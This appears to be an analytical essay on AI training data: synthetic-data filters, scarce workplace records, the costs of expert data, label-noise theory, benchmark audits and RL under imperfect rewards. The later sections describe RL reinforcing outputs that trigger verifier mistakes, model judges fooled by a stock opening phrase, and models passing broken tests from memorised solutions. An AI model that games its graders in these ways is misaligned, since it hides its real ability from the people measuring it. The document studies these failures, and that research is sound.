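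The effect is less abrupt in real training, but the same team saw it in its eigenvalue task. A new model trained on 10 million unfiltered answers did worse than the original model, which had trained on one-fiftieth as many examples. With a perfect filter, accuracy nearly doubled.

A model that is better at a task isn't necessarily better at filtering training data for it. Feng and colleagues had Llama 2 write news summaries and tried several ways of choosing which to train on. Comparing them with summaries written by professionals worked best. Selection by Llama 3 worked about as well as random selection, even though Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2. Llama 2's own selection did help, partly because the pool contained news articles that it had not trained on.

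Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied models trained repeatedly on their own filtered output. In their simplified mathematical case, the filter accepts data that roughly agree with its own estimate of the truth. With enough accepted data in each round, the model's estimate eventually reaches the filter's, so the model ends up with the filter's error. If the filter is off by 2 units, a model that starts 5 units from the truth improves until it is 2 units away, but a model that starts 1 unit away gets worse.

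Yi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds, the generator produced new digits and then trained on the tenth that a filter rated most realistic. When the filter had been trained on 60,000 real digits, the generator came close to one trained directly on all 60,000. It scored 21.2, against 17.6 for the other generator, on a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. With weaker filters, the images stopped improving early or got worse. The generator's gains therefore came from the real data used to train the filter.

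### Why rephrasing works without a check

These results suggest that when a model generates the answers, the value of the synthetic data depends on how well those answers are checked. Rephrasing seems to be an exception, because it can improve a model even though nobody checks the rewritten text for correctness.

In the clearest case, Niklaus and colleagues examined 1,000 mathematical rewrites from each of two models, Qwen 3 and SmolLM2. Every Qwen 3 sample had separate problem and solution sections, while only 68 per cent of the SmolLM2 samples contained complete solutions. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's text scored higher, averaging 16.6 against 14.5 across four kinds of rewriting. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of SmolLM2's text. Of the 1,000 Qwen 3 samples, 115 began with identical text, while the most common opening in the SmolLM2 samples appeared three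 times.

But most of SmolLM2's advantage came from reading comprehension, so the result doesn't show that unfinished solutions are good for learning mathematics. A model can learn vocabulary, facts and ways of explaining things from a rewritten page even if the exercise at the end is incomplete. The person who wrote the original page already supplied these, and the rewriting only has to preserve most of them. The rule therefore needs an exception for text whose value comes from its source.

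This exception is of limited use for the night shelter's fundraising plan. A developer could cheaply rephrase every public fundraising handbook, and a model trained on the results would probably learn the general advice more thoroughly. But to train on new plans drafted by a model, the developer would also need a way to tell which would raise money, such as a reader who can judge that or records of what similar charities tried and how much it raised.

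## Work that leaves no usable record, and the price of making one

Most employers keep the records of their work private, and the text that does become public, such as case studies and memoirs, mostly describes the work rather than recording it. A diplomat's 400-page memoir of a negotiation may leave out most of the offers, the order they came in and what each side knew at the time. A model trained to predict that memoir learns how people write about negotiating. To learn how to negotiate, it would need something closer to a transcript, along with each government's instructions to its negotiators.

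Code is unusual because the text of a program is also the finished work. Programmers also keep a history of their changes, much of it on the public site GitHub, and developers can turn that history into practice tasks almost automatically. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how this was done for one collection, SWE-rebench, starting with 450,000 proposed changes from 30,000 projects. A change is kept only if at least one test fails without it, every failing test passes with it, and no other test breaks. After this and other filters, 21,336 tasks remain, fewer than 5 per cent of the changes. Most of the raw record is therefore unusable even in programming, but there is so much of it that the loss hardly matters.

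### Why other work leaves so little behind

Some knowledge is never written down because the people who have it can't put it into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel gives the example of learning the saxophone in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). A child learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. If each pupil instead made one attempt and the teacher wrote notes on it for the next pupil, nobody would learn to play, however good the notes became.

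A model can learn a skill that nobody can explain if it has enough examples. Programs learned to recognise faces from labelled photographs, although nobody could write down the rules. Tacit knowledge is therefore a serious obstacle mainly where nobody records people doing the work. A fundraiser who senses that a donor is losing interest may be unable to say how she knows. A model could in principle learn to notice it from recordings of thousands of calls, along with a record of which donors gave, but few charities are likely to have these.

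Much other work does leave a written trace, but employers keep it private. 科创板日报's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the trace one computer fault might leave. A support ticket contains an employee's report that they can't log in, engineers discuss the cause in a chat, an email contains the solution, and the code history contains the repair. Together these record somebody doing the job. One company can hold a huge number of such records. Spirit Airlines, an American carrier that collapsed in May 2026, left 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages, according to ITPro's *Google just spent $10 million in an auction for Spirit Airlines data*.

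Even complete records contain few examples of rare events. If a certain kind of crisis strikes a charity once in 200 years on average, ten years of files from 1,000 charities would contain about 50 examples, and some of those charities would have handled the crisis badly.

### Reed's argument and the replies to it

Reed builds a general argument on these shortages. He is arguing against the idea that AI systems could automate AI research and then quickly surpass people at everything else, all without leaving the data centre. His reasoning runs as follows:

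1. A model can't master most tasks unless it practises them.
2. For most tasks, AI companies don't have the data that such practice requires.
3. Learning more from each example won't help, because in most cases the relevant data doesn't exist.
4. Simulations and synthetic data can't replace it.
5. The data will therefore become available only as people use AI throughout the economy.

Reed's main evidence that models need practice is how developers now spend their time. He cites Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, as saying that each environment takes an engineer about a week to build and corrects a single fault in a leading model. He argues that nobody would have to work this way if skills spread easily from task to task. This is reasonable evidence about current methods, but Mechanize sells these environments, and a developer might pay for extra practice just to perfect a skill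 its model had partly learned elsewhere. Experiments are needed to measure how far skills spread.

He writes that "there is no Github for closing a Series B" (a start-up's second big round of investment). He guesses that if the internet had never existed, AI programming would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to make up for the missing data, and he thinks most other work is in that position today. Advice is a poor substitute as training data because it comments on the work without recording how it was done.

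Reed describes the data as absent, "at least" in a form that companies can readily use. The qualification matters because some of the missing data can be bought. Three months after his essay, Google won an auction for Spirit's emails and chats, an existing record of office work that AI companies had been unable to access. But no buyer can recover a telephone call that nobody recorded.

Suppose a more efficient learner gets as much from one example as today's models get from k examples. Then n examples are worth k × n, which is still zero if n is zero. But for most professions n is small but not zero, and if k is 1,000, records of ten negotiations would be worth as much as 10,000 are now. Reed doubts that gains on that scale are coming, because he attributes most past improvement to better data and little to better algorithms.

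An efficient learner could also collect its own examples at work. In a comment on Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 essay, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that RL could work in a similar way. Current models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each experience, but Greenblatt considers these differences of degree and says models are improving at both. Reed replies that researchers confined to a data centre couldn't tell which learning method was best without a varied set of real problems to try it on. This seems too strong, because they could compare methods on past cases with known results. If Greenblatt is right, a model would need less time in the workplace, but it would still need some.

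Simulation works best where somebody can write down the rules. Reed says the chatbot Claude writes compelling strategy advice for the card game Dominion but doesn't play it well. Yet a programmer could turn its rules into software and let a model play millions of games against itself, which is how the chess program AlphaZero became strong without studying human games. The same approach suits the parts of office work that follow published rules, such as filling in a tax return.

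Reed's harder case is work whose success depends on what other people want. He follows the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets bring together knowledge scattered among many people. Buyers reveal their preferences by buying, so that information doesn't exist before a product is on sale, and no simulator can contain it. Reed admits that this part of his argument is speculative. It is partly right for the night shelter. A simulation built from past appeals would probably predict the response to another Christmas letter quite well, but it would have little relevant data if the shelter wanted to sell its donors shares in a new building.

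A model can also get better at a simulated test without getting better at the work. Reed says that on SWE-bench, a test made from real programming problems, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

Wide use already supplies some of the missing data, but Reed goes too far in concluding that the data will come only from there. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for an Epoch AI newsletter, note that the programming-tool company Cursor can build training tasks from its users' data. Kourabi and Patel say that such data let Cursor train a competitive model without a large laboratory's resources. Reed himself allows that a laboratory could recreate parts of the economy, for instance by opening factories and having the workers wear cameras, although he expects that to be slow and expensive. A laboratory could also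 buy old files or pay experts to produce new ones, so the cost of those options matters.

### Dwarkesh Patel on pre-built skills

Dwarkesh Patel made a related argument five months before Reed, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He observes that developers pay for environments that teach a model one skill at a time, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. People don't have to practice beforehand with every program they might use. He argues that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that AI that can do most human work isn't close if they won't.

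He illustrates this with a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. Part of the biologist's work was looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. The researcher said that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel agrees that this is possible, but each laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and the biologist will have some other small task next week. A separate round of training for each would take more work than it saved.

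In other words, building a skill in advance pays if

C < N × v,

where C is the cost of the training, N is the number of workplaces that use the skill and v is what it is worth to each of them. For spreadsheets N is in the millions, and Patel accepts that teaching a model common tools once makes sense. For one laboratory's slides N is 1. His claim is that most jobs contain a great deal of the second kind of skill. It is a claim about expense, and a cheaper way of training would weaken it.

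Patel and Reed disagree about what is holding AI back. Patel thinks the main problem is that AI learns too slowly. In robotics, for example, he points out that a person with little training can do useful work by operating today's robots remotely. He concludes that the machines are good enough but lack software that learns as quickly as a person. He thinks AI may take another five to ten years to match people at learning on the job. Reed thinks that even an AI that learned extremely well would be stuck without experience of the real world.

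They disagree less about later progress. Patel also expects much of it to come from AI at work, with many copies doing different jobs and pooling what they learn. He adds that the returns would fall, because the first 1,000 copies of an AI consultant would learn a lot and the next 1,000 less. In a comment on the essay, a reader objects that even poor learners could do something similar now. A large group of copies could notice which skill it lacked, collect data from customers and build its own training environment. The reader concedes that this wouldn't work for winning a war, since nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 wars.

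Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Patel's earlier essay, takes the most optimistic view of the data problem. He said that even if AI progress stalled, white-collar tasks should be automated within five years because data on them would be valuable enough and easy enough to collect. Patel answered that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. By late 2026, enough of this data was for sale to estimate its price.

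### Buying old records

Google paid $10 million for Spirit's files, or less than two cents per message. Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with experts and training data, had bid $7.5 million. Smalley (2026) reported in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* that a judge approved the sale in November 2026, after Google agreed to strict removal of personal details and to leave out health, safety and disciplinary records. Those exclusions protect the staff but also remove some of the files most likely to describe rare failures.

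Small companies sell their records too. In *Slack chats and internal data from failed startups*, Jacobs reports payments of $10,000 to $100,000 per company through SimpleClosure, a firm that helps start-ups shut down. Jacobs also reports privacy advocates' objections that employees may still be identifiable after their names are removed. According to 科创板日报, Mercor offered up to $300,000 for one start-up's internal data, but the founder refused. The same report says that Protege, which helps companies sell their data, had handled at least $100 million of deals by August 2026, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025.

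How much a model learns from such files is unclear. *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026) notes that no company has released a test comparing real records with the alternatives. Many of the sellers are failed companies, so their records may contain excellent examples of help-desk work but are probably a poor source for learning business strategy.

According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, OpenAI asked contractors for files from their past or current jobs, each paired with the original request, such as a manager's instruction. Each pair contains the request and the finished product, but not the steps between them.

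### Making records to order

A developer can fill some of that gap by paying an expert to do the work again. Kourabi and Patel describe contractors who design a task, write the expected solution and decide how to score an attempt. A fundraiser on such a contract could also note the options she rejected and why, which an ordinary plan leaves out. If scoring is difficult, the developer can skip RL and train the model to imitate her solution. In a lot of open-ended work, good examples are easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to find, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that imitation is more practical in such cases.

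Pay for training AI models varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) lists advertised rates of $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in one branch of physics and up to $120 for software engineers. The $400 rate is exceptional. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report, gives Mercor's own average as $111 an hour, with offers of $110 to $250 for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers. The industry-wide average, which includes simple tasks, is about $31.

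Barber and Denain report that an environment that copies an ordinary website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a faithful copy of a complex product like the chat program Slack at around $300,000. One copy can support hundreds of tasks, and developers can reuse it for later models. Each task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, and very occasionally $20,000. Exclusive access to a task or environment costs four to five times as much as access shared with competitors.

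Paying for data doesn't guarantee its quality. A founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't very hard, but managing them and checking their work is. Buyers also worry that contractors will have a language model do the work. A laboratory researcher complained that many copied websites have too many faults to be useful. Mercor's chief executive, however, says laboratories want three to four times as much expert work as his company can supply, so experts may be scarcer than the founder suggested.

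Total spending is large and growing fast. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the year from September 2025. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 per cent of it from AI model developers (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). By November its chief executive was claiming sales of $250 million a month (NDTV, *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*). Developers still spend far more on computing. Barber and Denain give a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026.

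### A budget for 800 occupations

Suppose a developer wants 10,000 expert-written tasks in each of 800 occupations. For comparison, DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts 923 American occupations and 18,797 kinds of task, or about 20 per occupation. At that average, 10,000 training tasks per occupation would give a model nearly 500 variations on each kind of task.

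Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, so an hour that earns an expert $111 costs the client about $167. At that rate, a task that takes five hours to write and check costs about $830, which is within the usual price range.

| Price per task | 10,000 tasks in one occupation | 800 occupations |
|---|---|---|
| $200, the bottom of the usual range | $2 million | $1.6 billion |
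| $830, five hours at Mercor's average | $8.3 million | $6.7 billion |
| $2,000, the top of the usual range | $20 million | $16 billion |
| $20,000, a rare price for very complex tasks | $200 million | $160 billion |

Training on the tasks costs extra. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at each task, using 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million tokens:

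64 × 500,000 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $480.

A task used in five training runs costs $2,400 in total, which comes to $24 million per occupation and $19.2 billion for all 800. The real figure could be much lower, because Mechanize wants to persuade developers to buy more expensive tasks, and a laboratory may pay less than $15 per million tokens to run its own model.

The middle estimate of $6.7 billion for writing the tasks is about a third of OpenAI's projected spending on research computing for 2026. One leading company could afford that over a few years, and several sharing the same tasks could do so more easily. But at five hours each, the tasks would take 40 million hours of expert work. Mercor pays its contractors a little over $4 million a day, which buys about 36,000 hours at its average rate. At that pace, the tasks would take its contractors about three years, even if somebody found a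 way to check that much work.

The number of tasks is the budget's weakest assumption, because nobody has shown that 10,000 would make a model as good as a professional at open-ended work. Reed guessed that programming alone would take tens of billions of hours, which is hundreds of times the labour in this budget for all 800 occupations. But he was imagining a world without the internet, and these tasks would be given to a model already trained on a great deal of text about every occupation on the list. The true requirement could be well above 10,000 in some fields and well below it in others.

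### What has to wait for events

Developers can pay experts to repeat their work and record it, and they can buy existing records of past events. For most routine professional work, the shortage of records is therefore a matter of cost, and the largest developers can afford to fix it. Covering a company's own habits and preferences is more expensive, because each set of records helps with only one workplace. A model that could learn these on the job would make a large difference.

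In the night shelter's field, $20 million would pay for 10,000 carefully explained fundraising plans at the top of the usual price range. A developer could also buy old files from a thousand charities, with accounts that show what they raised. But the new plans would be untested, and finding out how well one works takes a year. Nobody can buy donors' reactions to a kind of appeal that no charity has tried. Developers have to wait for this evidence, as they do for more examples of rare crises.

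Records can also go out of date. Reed credits the AI policy researcher Herbie Bradley with the point that using AI may change which tasks need doing. If every charity had a model write its letters, donors might stop responding to well-written letters, and the old files would no longer be a good guide to what raises money.

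## How common wrong labels are and what they do to learning from examples

Even careful experts get many labels wrong. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that specialists had written and vetted. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 42 per cent of the problems had contained errors. How much such errors harm training depends on how many there are, but even more on whether they are random.

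### Where wrong labels come from

Some wrong labels are accidental. If a programmer writing a test for the night shelter's donation function types 540 instead of the correct total, 450, the test will reject every correct function.

Others come from a question that leaves something out. If the shelter asks for each donor's total "in a given year", that could mean the calendar year or the tax year, but the tests will accept only one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), a report on a set of 500 real programming problems, includes a problem that describes only one fault in a mathematics library. Its tests came from a change that repaired three faults, and they check all three, so models often made the requested repair and still failed.

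A question can also have several right answers when the label records only one. Another problem in the same set is to change a tool that draws diagrams of programs. The problem's tests require a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the description, so a solution that does the same job under another name fails.

Experts who supply labels may also be wrong. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of difficult questions from specialists in many fields. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicts about 29 per cent of the recorded answers to the exam's text-only biology and chemistry questions. Those answers remain in dispute because in some cases the published research may be wrong.

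Slips are mostly random. The other kinds of error tend to recur, because a person who overlooks a second meaning in one question will probably overlook it in similar questions, and experts who learned from the same textbook share its mistakes. For example, someone who judges fundraising plans may occasionally tick the wrong box, but she may also reject every plan to sell shares to local residents because she has never seen one succeed.

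### The price of random errors

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) gives the standard result on random errors. A learner has to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a fundraising plan will reach its target. It has N possible rules for answering it, one of which is always right. Each label is wrong with probability η, regardless of the example. The learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

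Take a rule that is wrong in a share d of cases. It disagrees with a label when the rule is wrong and the label right, or when the rule is right and the label wrong:

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

If 30 per cent of labels are wrong, a perfect rule disagrees with 30 per cent of them. A rule that errs in a tenth of cases disagrees with 34 per cent, and one that errs in a fifth disagrees with 38 per cent. The better rule still disagrees with fewer labels, but a real difference of ten points has shrunk to four. The uncertainty of an average falls with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a difference 2.5 times smaller takes 2.5², or 6.25, times as many examples.

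Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives the exact statement. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule errs in less than a share ε of cases if the number of examples is at least

m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²).

Strictly, η is the upper limit that the learner assumes for the rate of wrong labels. Angluin and Laird show that the learner can work out such a limit from the labels themselves by trying 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16 and so on, using more examples each time. The table uses a million possible rules, an error of less than 5 per cent and a 1 per cent chance of failure.

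| Labels wrong at random | Data needed, relative to perfect labels | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 15,300 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 23,900 |
| 30% | 6.25 | 95,600 |
| 45% | 100 | 1.5 million |
| 50% | no amount is enough | – |

The formula gives a number of examples that is certain to be enough, but fewer may do. Laird later found a better bound that grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². The multipliers are therefore a rough guide, and they apply to choosing between two answers, which is far simpler than writing a plan. But they suggest that moderate random error is manageable. A developer with 10 per cent of labels wrong needs somewhat more labels, and the number needed rises steeply as the error rate gets close to half.

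### How a model can be more accurate than its labels

In the row for 30 per cent, the learner finds a rule that errs in less than 5 per cent of cases, which is less than a sixth of the labels' error rate, even though nothing marks which labels are wrong. This happens because one rule on the learner's list fits all the correct labels, and no rule on the list can reproduce the random mistakes.

The advantage disappears if the learner can memorise the verdicts. Suppose the list of rules contains every possible set of verdicts on K plans. It then has 2^K rules, so ln N grows in proportion to K, and the formula requires more examples than there are plans. A model that stores each verdict separately copies the wrong ones along with the right ones and has no way to correct them. A student can therefore be more accurate than its noisy teacher only when it has to find a pattern that holds across many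 cases.

Finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples may also take too much computing. Angluin and Laird prove that this can be intractable even for very simple kinds of rule, although they give a fast method for one important class. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that researchers can adapt many efficient learning methods to reach any desired accuracy under random errors.

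Developers already rely on this effect. The Olmo 3 team labelled its preference data by assuming that the larger model's response in each pair was better, so some of the labels must be wrong. The labels can still teach the right preference as long as the larger model's response is better more often than not for every kind of request.

### When the same mistake recurs

Systematic error breaks that condition about every kind of request. Suppose a developer collects plans that would all succeed, a tenth of which involve selling shares to local residents. Readers wrongly reject 60 per cent of the share plans and 5 per cent of the rest. Overall, 10.5 per cent of the labels are wrong, which would do little harm if the errors were random.

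But on share plans, the correct rule disagrees with 60 per cent of the labels, while a rule that rejects every plan disagrees with only 40 per cent. A model trained on these labels will learn to reject every share plan. It will then be worse than the readers, who accept four in ten, and more labels from the same readers will only make this result more certain.

If the readers had wrongly rejected 40 per cent of the share plans instead of 60, the correct rule would fit the labels best. With enough examples, the model would learn to accept all the share plans and judge them better than the readers do. It would need about 25 times as many share plans as with perfect labels, and those are the rarer kind. The average error rate is therefore a poor guide to the outcome. The labels need to be right more than half the time within each kind of case that the model can tell apart. The same logic applies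 to Feng and colleagues' threshold for filtered answers, at which half of the kept answers are wrong.

Angluin and Laird give an extreme example in which 48 per cent of labels are wrong in nine-tenths of cases and 60 per cent are wrong in the remaining tenth. The average error rate is 49.2 per cent, which is below half. Yet a rule that gets that whole tenth wrong and everything else right disagrees with only 47.2 per cent of the labels, so it fits them better than the correct rule does.

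Theorists have also studied data that an opponent corrupts on purpose. Diochnos shows that if chance decides which labels the opponent may change, and these are fewer than half, learning takes no more examples than with random errors. An opponent who may also choose which cases to show can prevent accurate learning with much less corruption. Two rules might differ only on one kind of case, which makes up a share ε of the total. The opponent can add wrongly labelled examples of that kind until they are as common as the correctly labelled ones, and then no learner can tell which rule is right. This takes a corrupted share of only ε/(1 + ε), so to keep a model's error below 5 per cent, the corrupted share must stay below about 4.8 per cent.

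Few people who label data are trying to ruin a model, so that figure is a worst case. Still, unintended mistakes can gather in one kind of case, where they are harder to notice than random ones. When errors are random, the best rule's disagreement with the labels shows how many are wrong. The more consistent the errors are, the more this disagreement understates them, because a model can learn to copy them. If the shelter's readers rejected every share plan, for example, 14.5 per cent of labels would be wrong, but a model that copied the readers would disagree with only 4.5 per cent.

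### What auditors have found

In 2021 Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated that, on average, at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong in ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. Most of these labels were simple, such as the name of an object in a photograph. Audits of harder material in 2026 found much higher error rates.

SWE-bench Verified was a cleaned-up version of an earlier set of programming problems. In 2024 OpenAI had expert programmers review 1,699 problems from that set, with three people judging each one independently, and kept 500. In February 2026 it reported a second audit of 138 of those 500. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they raised. OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the audited problems. In 35.5 per cent, the tests demanded one particular implementation, and in 18.8 per cent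 they checked for features that the description omitted. The remaining faulty problems had other faults.

OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its model o3 failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts, and faulty problems are bound to be common among failures. If 5 per cent of the problems in a set are impossible because of bad labels, and a model solves 95 per cent of the sound ones, it fails on the impossible 5 per cent and on sound problems that make up another 4.75 per cent of the set. Bad labels then cause just over half of its failures. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16 per cent of the full set of 500. The true number is probably higher, partly because tests so lax that they pass a wrong solution would seldom cause a failure, so this way of choosing problems would tend to miss them.

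OpenAI then recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter screened all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by five engineers per task found 249. Those counts are 27 and 34 per cent of the whole set, and OpenAI settled on about 30 per cent. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports one person's audit of the full set, which found 15 to 24 per cent of tasks unsolvable. This is compatible with OpenAI's figure, which also includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

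The FrontierMath figure covers the entire set, so it avoids this selection problem. Epoch AI, which maintains the set, corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, for an error rate of 42 per cent. Errors were about as common in the hardest tier (19 of 50) as in the other three (128 of 300). Before the audit, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* had put the known uncorrected errors at 2 per cent and assumed 10 per cent to be conservative. The audit found about four times that assumed rate.

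### What this implies for training data

These audits examined only test sets. They are good evidence of what careful labelling achieves, since a test set is small and its makers have a strong reason to get it right. Training sets are usually far larger, and developers can't afford six engineers per example, so training labels are likely to be worse.

We can expect similar faults in code for a more specific reason. SWE-rebench filters its training tasks by running the tests before and after applying the original programmer's solution. This can't catch a test that requires a function name the task description never mentions, because the original solution always uses the right name.

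However, the figures of 42 and 59 per cent are not reliable estimates of the error rate of training data in mathematics or code. Test makers look for problems that are hard for the best models, and a problem with a wrong answer in the key looks very hard. Ordinary training data includes many easy examples that people label correctly. No one has measured the real rate with a comparable audit, and for fundraising plans there is no test set to audit.

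The effect in training also depends on the direction of the error. When developers use tests to choose which model-written solutions to train on, an over-strict test throws away good ones, which wastes computing and may leave the model with one style of answer. A test with gaps lets bad solutions into the training data, where the model will imitate them. In SWE-bench Pro, the engineers named such gaps as the most common issue for 9.4 per cent of the tasks, and the agents for 4.1 per cent, so over-strict tests and incomplete descriptions were the larger problem. (In reinforcement learning, where the model goes on producing new attempts against the same faulty tests, errors can act differently.)

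### How wrong labels distort measured progress

If a share e of a test's answer key is wrong, a model that is always right scores 1 − e. If all 19 errors in FrontierMath's hardest tier had turned correct answers into failures, a perfect model would have scored 62 per cent on the old version. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that the leading model scored 88 per cent on the corrected version in June 2026. Someone who saw scores level off near 60 per cent on the old version could easily have concluded that models had reached their limit.

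Correcting the errors in FrontierMath raised scores for all models and left their ranking broadly the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The theory predicts this when errors affect all models alike, because such errors shrink the differences between scores but keep their order. They distort comparisons over time more. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. A model that solved every problem except the 82 known to be faulty would score 83.6 per cent, so the benchmark had little room left to show improvement.

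A model can exceed these caps because it can pass a faulty test if it has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them had tests that required a parameter the description doesn't state explicitly, and the model's written reasoning mentioned which release of the software had introduced it. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the description for some tasks. The best score on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3 per cent, although a model that failed every broken task could have scored no more than 66 to 73 per cent. Incomplete tests and remembered solutions probably explain the difference. Bad labels can therefore hide or exaggerate progress, and a single score doesn't show which has happened.

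### Correcting labels or buying more of them

The flagged tasks in SWE-bench Pro received five reviews each, or 1,430 in total. OpenAI doesn't say how long the reviews took. If each took an hour, at the average $167 an hour that clients pay for a Mercor expert, the total would be about $240,000, or $835 per task. That is a small expense for a test that several companies rely on. But $835 is also about the cost of writing a new task, so reviewing every task this way in the earlier budget for 800 occupations would roughly double its $6.7 billion cost.

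For random errors, such reviews are often poor value. Suppose readers err at random on 10 per cent of plans. For every 100 plans that would be enough with perfect labels, the developer needs about 156 if each is read once. Taking the majority of three readings cuts the error rate to 2.8 per cent and the number of plans to about 112, but raises the number of readings from 156 to about 336. Three readings save money only if a new plan costs more than about four times as much as a reading. Otherwise, it is cheaper to get more plans and accept the errors.

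Correcting systematic errors is a better use of the money, but somebody has to find them first. In mathematics and code, AI has made them easier to find. Tech Jack Solutions describes the FrontierMath audit as an AI-assisted review, and OpenAI writes that models can now find faults in tests at a scale that was previously impractical for people. When a strong model repeatedly disagrees with a label, a person can work through the proof or run the program to determine which is correct.

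A model's disagreement with the labels is less useful for fundraising plans. The model may have learned the readers' prejudice against share plans from the same handbooks, in which case it will repeat their mistake. Even if it disagrees, no proof can show whether the model or the readers are right. The labels limit the model to what the readers believe until some charities sell shares to their neighbours and report how much they raised.

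## What wrong rewards do to reinforcement learning

When a model learns from labeled examples, every wrong label affects its training. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, so a verifier's mistake has an effect only if the model produces an output that triggers it. Training then makes the model more likely to produce that output again. Wrong rewards can therefore do less harm than wrong labels or much more, and studies from 2025 and 2026 reach opposite conclusions about which happens.

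### How a group of attempts becomes a lesson

Most of these studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, and Olmo 3's training uses a variant. In both, the model makes several attempts at a task, the verifier scores them, and training favours those that score above the group's average. GRPO also divides each attempt's distance from the average by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary, and limits how much one update can change the model.

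If three of eight attempts pass, each pass gets a weight of +1.29 and each failure gets −0.77. These weights depend only on how the attempts in the group score relative to each other. A verifier that marks every attempt too low by the same amount does no harm, because the group's average falls by that amount too.

The harmful mistakes are false acceptances, in which a bad attempt gets the reward, and false rejections, in which a good one doesn't. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both. A rule-based mathematics checker may reject 12/36 because the answer key has 1/3, and in one analysis the paper cites, more than 38 per cent of the answers that such a checker rejected were correct. Models used as judges tend to make false acceptances instead. In tests the paper cites, they accepted 35 to 67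 per cent of wrong answers that began with a phrase like "Let's solve this problem step by step".

### The threshold at zero

Let a be the share of good attempts that a verifier accepts (its true-positive rate) and b the share of bad attempts that it accepts (its false-positive rate). The same two numbers determined how much a filter improves synthetic data. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that in RL the direction of learning depends on the difference between them:

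J = a − b.

If good attempts earn an average reward of a, bad attempts earn an average of b, and a share p of the attempts are bad, the overall average is (1 − p)a + pb. With J = a − b, good attempts earn pJ more than this average and bad attempts earn (1 − p)J less. Training therefore favours good attempts when J is positive, bad ones when J is negative, and neither when J is zero.

Suppose two people score fundraising plans for the night shelter. The first accepts 85 per cent of good plans and 30 per cent of bad ones, so J, the difference between the two rates, is 0.55. If half the plans in a group are good, the average reward is 0.575, and a good plan scores on average 0.275 above that. The second prefers ambitious targets, which charities seldom reach. She accepts 40 per cent of good plans and 50 per cent of bad ones, so J is −0.10. For the same group, her average reward is 0.45, and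 a good plan scores on average 0.05 below that. A model trained on her verdicts gets worse the longer it trains.

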